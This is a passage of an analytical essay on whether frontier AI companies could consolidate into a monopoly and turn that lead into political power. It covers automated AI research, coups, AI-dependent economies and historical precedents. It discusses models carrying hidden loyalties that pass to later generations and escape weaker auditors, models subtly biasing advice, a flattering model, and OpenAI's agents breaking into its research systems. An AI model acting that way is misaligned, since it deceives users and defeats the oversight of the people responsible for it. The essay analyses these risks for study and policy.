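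A follower therefore needs other ways to save. Goldstein and Salib point out that large increases in compute produce modest gains in performance, so a developer that accepts a slightly weaker model can spend far less. It can also avoid the leaders' mistakes or train on the output of their models. Even so, its costs will rise with the leaders' costs. If a follower always spends a tenth of what the leader spends, and the leader's spending triples every year, the follower's triples too. The number of followers could then shrink, as the number of leaders did.

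Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small relative to demand. They cite roughly $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users, and expected revenue of over $13 billion in 2025. If two companies each had those costs, merging them would save $1 billion out of $12 billion, or about 8 percent. But the $1 billion is a speculative figure for training a single model, and developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and the next model. In Amodei's example, training takes half of all compute, so merging two such companies would save a quarter of their combined compute bill. If research costs count too, the case for natural monopoly is stronger than Goldstein and Salib allow.

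Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers, and rely heavily on problems whose answers software can check. Progress depends on engineers who can devise good problems and virtual training environments, and their work doesn't require hundreds of millions of users. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again for skills that are hard to train in software, such as an electrician's.

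A large user base has other benefits. Kshirsagar notes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that a company selling access to a model can see from the traffic which of its customers' products are succeeding, and then build competing ones. More important, customers bring in revenue, without which, Amodei said, a developer could not raise capital or sign contracts for next year's compute. Revenue from more users pays for more compute, which produces a better model and attracts more users. This loop works much as the data loop was supposed to, and reinforcement learning does not weaken it. A follower that gives its model away gets little benefit from this loop.

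Newcomers have reached the front before. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the basic invention behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three of one ranking within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Staying at the front has been harder, and by 2026 xAI, now SpaceXAI, was renting a whole data center to Anthropic.

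### What a six-month lead is worth

A free model limits what the leaders can charge, because no customer will pay much more for a slightly better answer. Goldstein and Salib infer that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. Last spring's model may be good enough to draft a letter, but buyers have reason to pay for the best model on long jobs, where small differences compound. If one system fails at 1 percent of steps and another at 2 percent, and any failure ruins the job, then over 100 steps the better system succeeds 37 percent of the time and the other 13 percent.

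Revenue suggests that many of them do. The best Chinese models are only about six or seven months behind, yet China's leading companies earn a tenth of what the two American leaders do. Part of the difference must have other causes, since some Western firms distrust Chinese suppliers, Chinese prices are lower, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. Followers could also be holding down the leaders' prices without taking many of their sales. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its best model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a better one that August. But the cost of running models was also falling, so the lower price doesn't show that profit margins were thin.

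A six-month lead can also last long enough to earn back the money spent on it. In six months, Anthropic would take in about $32 billion at its July rate, and its entire compute bill would be about $20 billion at the third-quarter rate. Not all of that revenue depends on being ahead, and Anthropic has other costs, but revenue on this scale could let a company keep paying for one short lead after another.

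Fast followers do the least to check leading companies when those companies keep their strongest models unreleased. Rivals can't train on the output of a model they can't use, and a cheaper alternative can't push down the price of a model that isn't for sale. The six-month figure is based on released models, so it leaves out the time a leader spends using a model privately. scaling01's projected lag for Chinese developers rises to ten months if it is counted from the day Anthropic's staff first had a version of Mythos Preview, instead of from its launch.

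Goldstein and Salib are writing about the market for models that companies sell, and they think the sellers could be powerful even if they compete fiercely. In one scenario they sketch for 2045, four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of a world economy worth $672 trillion. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but, because of fierce competition, keeps only around 1 percent as profit, like a grocery chain. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful."

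### Would a financial bust leave fewer companies?

A collapse in funding could reduce the number of competitors faster than rising costs would. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

After the Panic of 1873, Kshirsagar writes, bankers and larger lines bought up failed American railroads, and by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two-thirds of the track. Electricity consolidated after the utility magnate Samuel Insull's empire collapsed in 1932, and telecommunications after the dot-com crash. Each time investors lost money, but the public kept tracks, power stations or fiber that lasted for decades. He estimates that AI chips are useful for only one to three years. A newcomer who bought a failed company's data center would therefore get obsolete equipment,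 and only companies able to keep buying new chips could keep competing. His conclusion depends heavily on that estimate, because if chips stay useful for five years, a crash would leave much more usable equipment for newcomers to buy.

Investors have recently become nervous. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 10 percent in one week in November 2026, just as Anthropic went public in the largest share sale ever. A leadership crisis at Nvidia and high interest rates contributed to the fall. In March, *After the AI Crash* (2026) had described companies investing trillions of dollars on the basis of tens of billions in revenue. Revenue has since grown, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone were taking in over $100 billion a year by July. But Croucher cites forecasts that America's biggest technology firms could invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

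Developers take a financial risk because they commit to compute before they know how much demand there will be. Amodei told Patel that a company which bought for a boom in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the boom came a year late. Some companies are already in trouble. Character.AI, which offered virtual companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Dayen (2026) reports in *The Week AI Blinked?* that it had 12 million active users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or about 70 cents per user. It switched to cheaper models and restricted free use, which drove away its most committed customers. Character.AI was not at the front, but its failure shows that even a low marginal cost can bankrupt an AI company whose users pay little.

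One of the leaders could fail too. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made enormous losses. A week earlier, they had reported that its latest funding round fell well short of a $30 billion target. In the worked example, a bust that halved the number of buyers would leave room for two firms instead of three.

The companies most likely to survive a bust are those with other sources of income. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that big technology firms can absorb short-term losses and are best placed to gain in the long run. Kshirsagar expects Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to last because of their free cash flow, the cash left over after investment. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank has since found that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for most of the American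 hyperscalers, and that they are filling the gap with debt. They are weaker than Kshirsagar assumed, but they could cut back on data centers and rely on income from search, advertising or office software. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business to fall back on. A bust might therefore leave about as many companies at the front as there are now, with data-center owners in place of the independent developers.

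Investors currently seem to see Anthropic as one of the stronger companies. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on November 25 while those of AI infrastructure companies kept falling, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models could serve the same purpose after a crash as cheap fiber did after 2000, since published weights don't wear out. They would help anyone who wanted to use AI, but would do less for a company trying to reach the front, which would still need new chips and money to train the next model.

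### If AI can build AI

Amodei raised an objection to his own forecast. Expertise is part of what keeps newcomers out, and if AI models can produce new models themselves, that expertise could spread through the whole economy. There would then be "no moat around anything at all", in AI or any other industry. He thought this could happen only well after the arrival of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and only if safety and security problems had been solved. Patel thought AI companies might lose their advantage sooner than others, because AI research depends so heavily on raw intelligence and new methods in the field already spread unusually fast.

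Even if AI made expertise cheap, companies would still have to pay for chips. Suppose that 100 of the fixed cost of 300 in the example pays for expertise and 200 for compute. If AI makes the expertise free, the market can support four firms instead of three. The field would open up completely only if compute also became cheap or mattered much less.

Amodei's objection also depends on everyone having access to the AI that does the research. But the company that builds it will have it first and may not sell it. Korinek and Vipra expect a developer with better internal models to make faster progress on the next ones, which could turn a small lead into a monopoly.

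## Could automated AI research make a small lead permanent?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and Cotra considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. In June 2026 she argued that if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now. She sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

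### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader, with ability measured in months of progress at the normal pace. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to speed up the leader's research tenfold. The follower reaches the same point three months later and speeds up by the same amount.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Gap |
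|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The gap grows from three months' worth of progress to 30 months' worth and then stops growing. On Epoch AI's index, where the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, that would be an increase from 3.5 points to 35.

Faster research makes a lead in capability bigger, but not permanent. The follower stays three months behind, so at month six it is where the leader was at month three. If progress later returned to its normal pace because the easy improvements had run out, the follower would keep moving quickly for three more months, and the gap in capability would shrink to three months of normal progress again.

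The lag in time changes only if the two companies take different amounts of time to cover the same ground:

new lag = old lag + follower's time − leader's time.

If the leader makes 120 months' worth of normal progress in 12 months, a follower that starts three months behind and moves at five times the normal pace needs 24 months to do the same, so its lag grows to 15 months. If the follower can copy some of the leader's work and move at 12 times the normal pace, it needs ten months, and its lag falls to one month. The follower can keep up even if it is slower than the leader is now, as long as it is as fast as the leader was at the same level of ability.

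### How fast could research become?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how much AI research might speed up once AI does all of it. They calculate that if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least 2 million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

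Their model relates the quality of AI software, *A*, to the amount of research labor, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI does all the research, better software means a larger automated workforce, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Progress then accelerates if *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

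Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

A three-month lead gives a much larger advantage as AI research accelerates. At today's pace, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as that of a follower three months behind. After 17 months of acceleration, the leader's software has doubled in quality nine times and the follower's a little over five times, so the leader's is about 14 times as good.

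These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent interval for *r* extends well below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips. Researchers also disagree about the prospect of explosive growth. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more skeptical of it than staff at the leading companies. The staff see more of the work, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in it.

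### What would narrow the lag?

Ideas spread between companies, which helps followers catch up. A follower that learns which of twenty ideas worked can skip the other nineteen experiments, and engineers who change employers take that knowledge with them. Anthropic takes the risk of leaks seriously. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks this autumn studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Leaks through staff may become rarer as AI does more of the research, since fewer people will know the details and AI systems can't leave to work for a rival.

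Followers can also train on the output of released models, which saves them much of the work of discovery. Stealing a model's weights would help them far more, because they would get the automated researchers as well as the product. In the table above, a theft at month six would close a gap of thirty months' worth of progress at once. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep weights from getting out by running some automated research on networks with no outside connection. That would make theft harder but also protect the leader's advantage.

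Shortages of compute would hold back the leader as well as the follower. Chan and colleagues report that better software alone cannot set off an explosion in AI progress if the experiments needed to test new ideas must grow in step with the largest training runs. Training runs can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. If these limits held research to twice its normal pace, a three-month lead would amount to six months of normal progress, instead of the thirty months it would amount to at ten times the pace.

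A leader can also lose time through its own accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into its research systems in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A follower that kept working would have gained two weeks. If research were moving at ten times the normal pace, that would equal twenty weeks of normal progress.

### What would widen it?

The most important difference between companies may be how many automated researchers each can run. In the model above, a follower with half the leader's compute would have half the research labor when it reached the same software quality. It would then progress at 0.5^1.40, or 38 percent, of the leader's pace at the same quality. The nine doublings that took the leader 17 months would take the follower 45 months, and a three-month lag would grow to about 31 months.

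That is probably too pessimistic. An exponent of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, but in practice some of them would duplicate one another's work. With an exponent of 0.5, the follower would move at 71 percent of the leader's pace, so it would still fall further behind, but more slowly.

The three American leaders had fairly similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, which should help them keep up with one another. All Chinese companies together owned less compute than Anthropic alone was using, so they would have much more trouble keeping up.

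Revenue could widen the differences. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. A company growing at that rate can outbid rivals for chips. But factories and data centers take years to build, so during a rapid acceleration the leader would mostly have to buy existing capacity. Some of it would come from weaker competitors, as when SpaceXAI rented a data center to Anthropic.

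Keeping the best model in-house would also widen the lag, because followers couldn't use it in their own research. To prevent this, Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. But a company that keeps its best model to itself loses revenue, unless an older model sells just as well.

### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. People supervised this work only at a high level. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figure.

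If Claude took over 26 days of work on a 100-day project and finished it instantly, the project would take 74 days, making it about 35 percent faster, not 26 percent. The real gain could be smaller if Claude took over easy tasks, or tasks nobody would otherwise have done. It could also be larger, because Claude helps people with the other 74 percent of the work. The 26 percent figure shows that the division of labor inside one company changed very quickly, but it is little evidence of how much sooner the next model will arrive. It also can't show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, which publishes different measures.

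OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still decide what to work on, and they had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. AI systems' judgment may be improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose the next step as well as a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

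It is hard to work out from such figures how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's productivity, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Experiments could in principle settle this, but METR (2026) reported in February that many software developers were refusing to take part in its trials because they didn't want to work without AI.

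When staff become more productive, progress speeds up by a smaller factor because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had said that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it was seeing.

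By the autumn, METR thought the doubling had happened, as it found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR also cautioned that progress on messier tasks might not have sped up as much.

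The best outside evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research reached outsiders late. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible. With disclosure this late, a company could pull well ahead before anyone outside it knew.

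### Are the leaders pulling apart?

METR estimates that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It offers two explanations for the difference, and neither implies that Anthropic is pulling away from the field. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If the two rates were accurate, Anthropic would make about six months' more progress than the field each year, measured at the old pace.

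Anthropic also started from behind, and Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its jump in the spring may have been catching up. Even with scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview, Anthropic was only two points ahead of OpenAI's best released model in May, which is less than two months of progress at the usual pace. In late November, Gul still described a contest among three companies.

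AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before without giving one company a lasting lead. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All three leaders adopted the method and stayed within months of one another, matching the pattern in the table, where every company speeds up in turn. But the method spread partly because companies were selling models that used it. An automated researcher that a company kept for its own use might spread much more slowly.

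Chinese developers' models have probably fallen further behind in ability, even though their lag in months has hardly changed. If frontier models now improve 1.4 times as fast as they used to, a seven-month lag equals about ten months of progress at the old pace.

### How three companies could become one

If all three companies had similar amounts of compute and learned of important ideas within months, they would go through the same acceleration one after another. The leader might be far more capable for a while, but the others would catch up when progress slowed. To stay in front, a company would have to either run many more automated researchers than its rivals and keep its methods and weights from them, or use its temporary advantage to stop them from continuing.

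Automated AI research could let a company with a small lead drive out its rivals through ordinary competition. Customers may accept a model that is three months behind, but few would pay much for one that is thirty months' worth of progress behind. A follower that lost its customers could no longer pay for compute, and the leader could rent the capacity it gave up. Three companies could become one this way even if the others would have caught up technically in another three months. However, a rich parent company or a government could keep a follower going without customers.

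To take those customers, the leader has to sell a model, which rivals can then try to copy. But if its AI progress is ten times the normal pace, it can sell an old model. At month six in the table, the leader could sell its model from month four, which would be ten months of normal progress ahead of the follower's best. Its own researchers would be using a model another twenty months ahead.

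## How could control of advanced AI become lasting political power?

A company thirty months ahead of its rivals still could not tax or arrest anyone, however rich it was. 80,000 Hours puts the combined wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion. That buys a lot of influence, but they still need other people to do anything large, and those people can quit, strike or tell a reporter what they have seen. Amazon needs 1.5 million workers to run, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak.

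Even a dictator depends on other people's cooperation. He needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out his orders and workers whose output he can tax. He can use money and authority to obtain their cooperation, but they can still withhold it, and if enough of them refuse at once, he loses power. Someone who controlled enough capable AI systems and robots would need much less cooperation from people.

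80,000 Hours describes three ways someone could turn control of advanced AI into political power. They could seize a government, grow rich enough to bypass it, or weaken other people's ability to understand what is happening and resist. The experts it consulted disagree about which of these matters most. Success at any one would make the others easier.

### Seizing a government

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors that could remove this protection once AI is much more capable than it was in 2025.

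AI systems that replace soldiers or officials might obey whoever heads the institution, even if nobody planned a coup. Heads of state usually command the armed forces, so they have a legitimate reason to ask that military AI systems obey them. Engineers must then decide what a system should do if a head of state gives an illegal order or disagrees with the courts about the law. In a war scare, the army might deploy the systems before anyone had decided this.

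A system could also have a hidden loyalty, like the one Cedar's engineers planted in the earlier example. In 2025 the three researchers thought it would be very difficult to plant one in a prominent model without anyone noticing. But if AI did the research instead of people, an executive would need no accomplices, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next. Auditors might miss the loyalty if their own AI was much weaker than the company's.

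The third risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. A company that, out of caution, keeps a dangerous model from the public and then from most of its staff may leave access only to a few executives whom nobody monitors.

In the simplest case, a government automates part of its armed forces and one person gains command of that part, openly or in secret. Nobody else can then gather enough force in time to stop him. The automated part can be small, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army stayed out.

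Most versions of this route require armed forces to adopt many weapons that need no human operator, and armies have good reasons to do this slowly. They can also buy from several companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems affects only some of the force. A usurper who won at home would still face other nuclear-armed states. Forethought's researchers reply that fear of a foreign rival could overcome an army's caution, and that having several equally capable companies would reduce the danger without removing it. The objection is strong for now, because people still operate most weapons and would have to obey the usurper or stand aside, but it weakens as governments automate more of their forces.

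### Economic dominance

A company could also gain power legally by becoming the main source of a government's income. Governments in rich countries rely largely on taxes that workers pay, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, that revenue would come from the owners of AI instead.

This worry is known as the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to be less democratic and less free. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), every industry could come to resemble resource extraction, producing wealth for anyone with the capital to rent AI workers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of states that live on oil money. It claims that most of their citizens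 live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, which suggests that people could keep a comfortable income and still lose their political power. The curse is not automatic, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway has always needed its workers, and a country that relies on AI might not.

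In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes how AI companies might reach this position, though he presents this as an unlikely worst case. In his scenario, a government wants growth and fears China, so it exempts AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data, then helps to finance and protect them. Cheap capital and light regulation let the companies buy up their suppliers and customers. Other firms also come to depend on them, to their own disadvantage.

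Suppose a firm has annual sales of $100 million, wages of $60 million and other costs of $30 million, which leaves a profit of $10 million. It replaces its staff with AI that costs $20 million a year, and its profit rises to $50 million. But rebuilding a human workforce would now cost $65 million a year. The AI company can therefore raise its price to just under $65 million, which leaves the firm with a profit of about $5 million, less than it made before it automated. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If a competitor offers an older model that can do the same work for $30 million, the AI company can't charge much more than that.

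Governments could also face hold-up. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare payments, so the government would have to negotiate new taxes with the AI sector, which would gain a say in how the money was spent. The sector could also threaten to withdraw its systems, which Carvalho likens to a national strike. This would need the agreement of only a few executives, whereas a strike by workers needs thousands of people to agree. Economic models tend to leave out such bargaining. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that its model assumes the government can collect a tax on AI, when in reality the owner would lobby and threaten to leave.

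Competition between AI companies would limit these threats, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power of workers. Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power partly because riots and strikes would have stopped production. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, but the owner of an automated estate would need no workers, no matter how many companies sold the machines. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots for its own household and land. The family no longer sells anything or pays anyone, so the government has no transactions to tax.

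An even more extreme possibility is that one country or company outgrows everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates it with two economies on the same growth path, of which A has a head start of *c*:

*E*_A = e^((*t*+*c*)^*n*) and *E*_B = e^(*t*^*n*).

If *n* = 1, both economies grow at a constant rate, and A stays e^*c* times as large as B. If *n* = 2, growth keeps accelerating. With *c* = 1, A is e^(2*t*+1) times as large as B, or about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. By then A has more than 99 percent of their combined output, although B is still only the same length of time behind. As with a lead in AI research, B would catch up if growth leveled off or if B could copy or buy A's technology.

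Workers would lose all their leverage only if AI and robots replaced nearly all of them, and experts have little idea when that might happen. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50 percent chance of automating all human occupations only by 2116. Slow adoption would give governments decades to change how they raise and share money.

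People can also keep political power without working. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Retired people pay little income tax and can't strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. 80,000 Hours replies that elections may be too infrequent to keep up with very fast change, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them. Votes are still the best protection against this route to power, provided that voters decide how to tax AI while the government can still function without the companies' money.

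### Dependence on a few companies' systems

Governments and voters may come to rely on AI because it gives better advice than people do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions this way without anyone plotting to take it. Offices that keep people doing the work fall behind those that hand it to AI. Companies that profit from this change then speed it up by using their money to influence policy and public opinion.

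In a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI supplies a government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. Citizens ask their own AI assistants, most of which run on one of the two companies' models, and hear that the merger is in the national interest. The bias in the advice is too subtle for weaker models to detect.

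Copies of a biased model mislead every office that uses them, and in the same direction. This can happen without the company intending it, since careless training can also bias a model.

Control of AI could also give companies power over people's private lives. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers have released personal agents since mid-2026. These assistants can act for their users, and the companies want people to use them for shopping, news, messages and government services. The company behind a dominant agent could influence which sellers and which news its users see, and could cut off people or businesses it wanted to punish. Established technology companies have a head start because their assistants can draw on their existing products. Colville counts 29 such products at Google,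 including Gmail and Maps, and 18 at Microsoft.

Dependence gives a company this much power only if users can't easily switch to another system or check what it tells them. Colville accepts that the risks are lower when people can switch agents. AI could even make voters harder to fool. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that citizens could use it to compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with past statements. They could also check one company's model against another's at almost no cost.

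A second opinion is less useful when both advisers have the same interest. Three rival companies would disagree about whose model is best, but all might prefer low taxes on AI. Switching providers may also get harder. A user can easily leave a chatbot, but an agent that has handled somebody's mail, payments and appointments for five years is harder to replace. Switching would be harder still for a ministry that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

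### What company leaders say they intend

People would mostly become dependent by choice, so it matters what the companies' leaders think people should hand over to AI. The leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

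Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

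Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that letting AI govern would be "a terrible idea", a phrase Altman also used, but his view was mixed on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he might accept limits on how independently AI builds the next AI and on uses that eliminate jobs faster than people can adapt. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

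These executives sell competing products, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will do. Anthropic had gone public the week before Amodei's reply, and on the day he replied its shares fell below their first-day price, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). None of the executives said he wanted political power, but that is also weak evidence, because few people who wanted it would say so.

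Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is also hard to maintain. A minister may sign every decision, but if AI gathers the evidence, predicts the results and drafts the options, the minister has little left to decide. The slogans about human control don't specify which humans should have it, so control by six chief executives would satisfy them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman address this briefly, writing that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for what any of these companies are building.

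Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of governments and companies whether or not they want it to. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he urged an audience in October to reject this belief. He published the lecture in November as his own opinion, not OpenAI's. If he is right about his colleagues, their fatalism may matter more than their intentions, because people who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to design systems to prevent it.

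### How far private power has gone before

The English East India Company gained more political power than any AI company has, and it used all three routes. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Other Indian princes accepted its troops for protection and came to depend on them. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

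The British state slowly ended the company's power. The company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for a loan, and Parliament used the opportunity to begin supervising it. In 1784 Parliament put the company's political decisions under a government board, and it later took away the trading monopolies. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled. The rebellion failed, but it persuaded Parliament to transfer the company's territories to the Crown in 1858. Indians remained under British rule until 1947.

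American companies of the late nineteenth century had great wealth but much less armed force of their own. Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of the country's oil around 1880. When the Treasury was running short of gold in 1895, it turned to the banker J. P. Morgan for more. But when Carnegie Steel sent some 300 hired guards against strikers at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892, the strikers drove them off. The company got its plant back only after the governor sent in the state militia.

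Voters, journalists and courts reduced these companies' power without a revolution. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. Two constitutional amendments followed in 1913, one allowing a federal income tax and the other letting voters elect senators directly. John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil's founder, grew richer after the breakup, but the courts had shown that they could overrule him.

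In both cases, the government had more force than the company and eventually used it. The people under the company's power gained a say only in the United States, where many of them could already vote. Both governments also had plenty of time. The United States broke up Standard Oil 21 years after passing the Sherman Act, whereas in the model by Chan and colleagues, AI research reaches ten times its normal pace in about 17 months. An automated army would also have no soldiers who could rebel, as the Indian soldiers did, and it would face no strikers.

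### What would make the result hard to reverse

Many dictators have fallen to their own generals or ministers. As Forethought points out, a ruler with loyal AI could replace even the allies who helped him to power, so nobody close to him would be able to remove him. Popular revolt would be harder too, because AI can watch far more people than human police can. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helped to quell further unrest. That system still needs police officers to make the arrests.

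A government that controlled advanced AI might still face foreign pressure. 80,000 Hours notes that a single world power would have no outside enemies, but if there were two blocs, each could shelter the other's dissidents or try to weaken its government. But rulers could also cite the threat from the other bloc as a reason to keep emergency powers.

A government with working courts and human police could still tax, break up or take over even a very rich company if the company's data centers were in its territory. The company's wealth would become permanent power only if it also controlled the people or machines that enforce the law, or if the government could no longer function without its systems.

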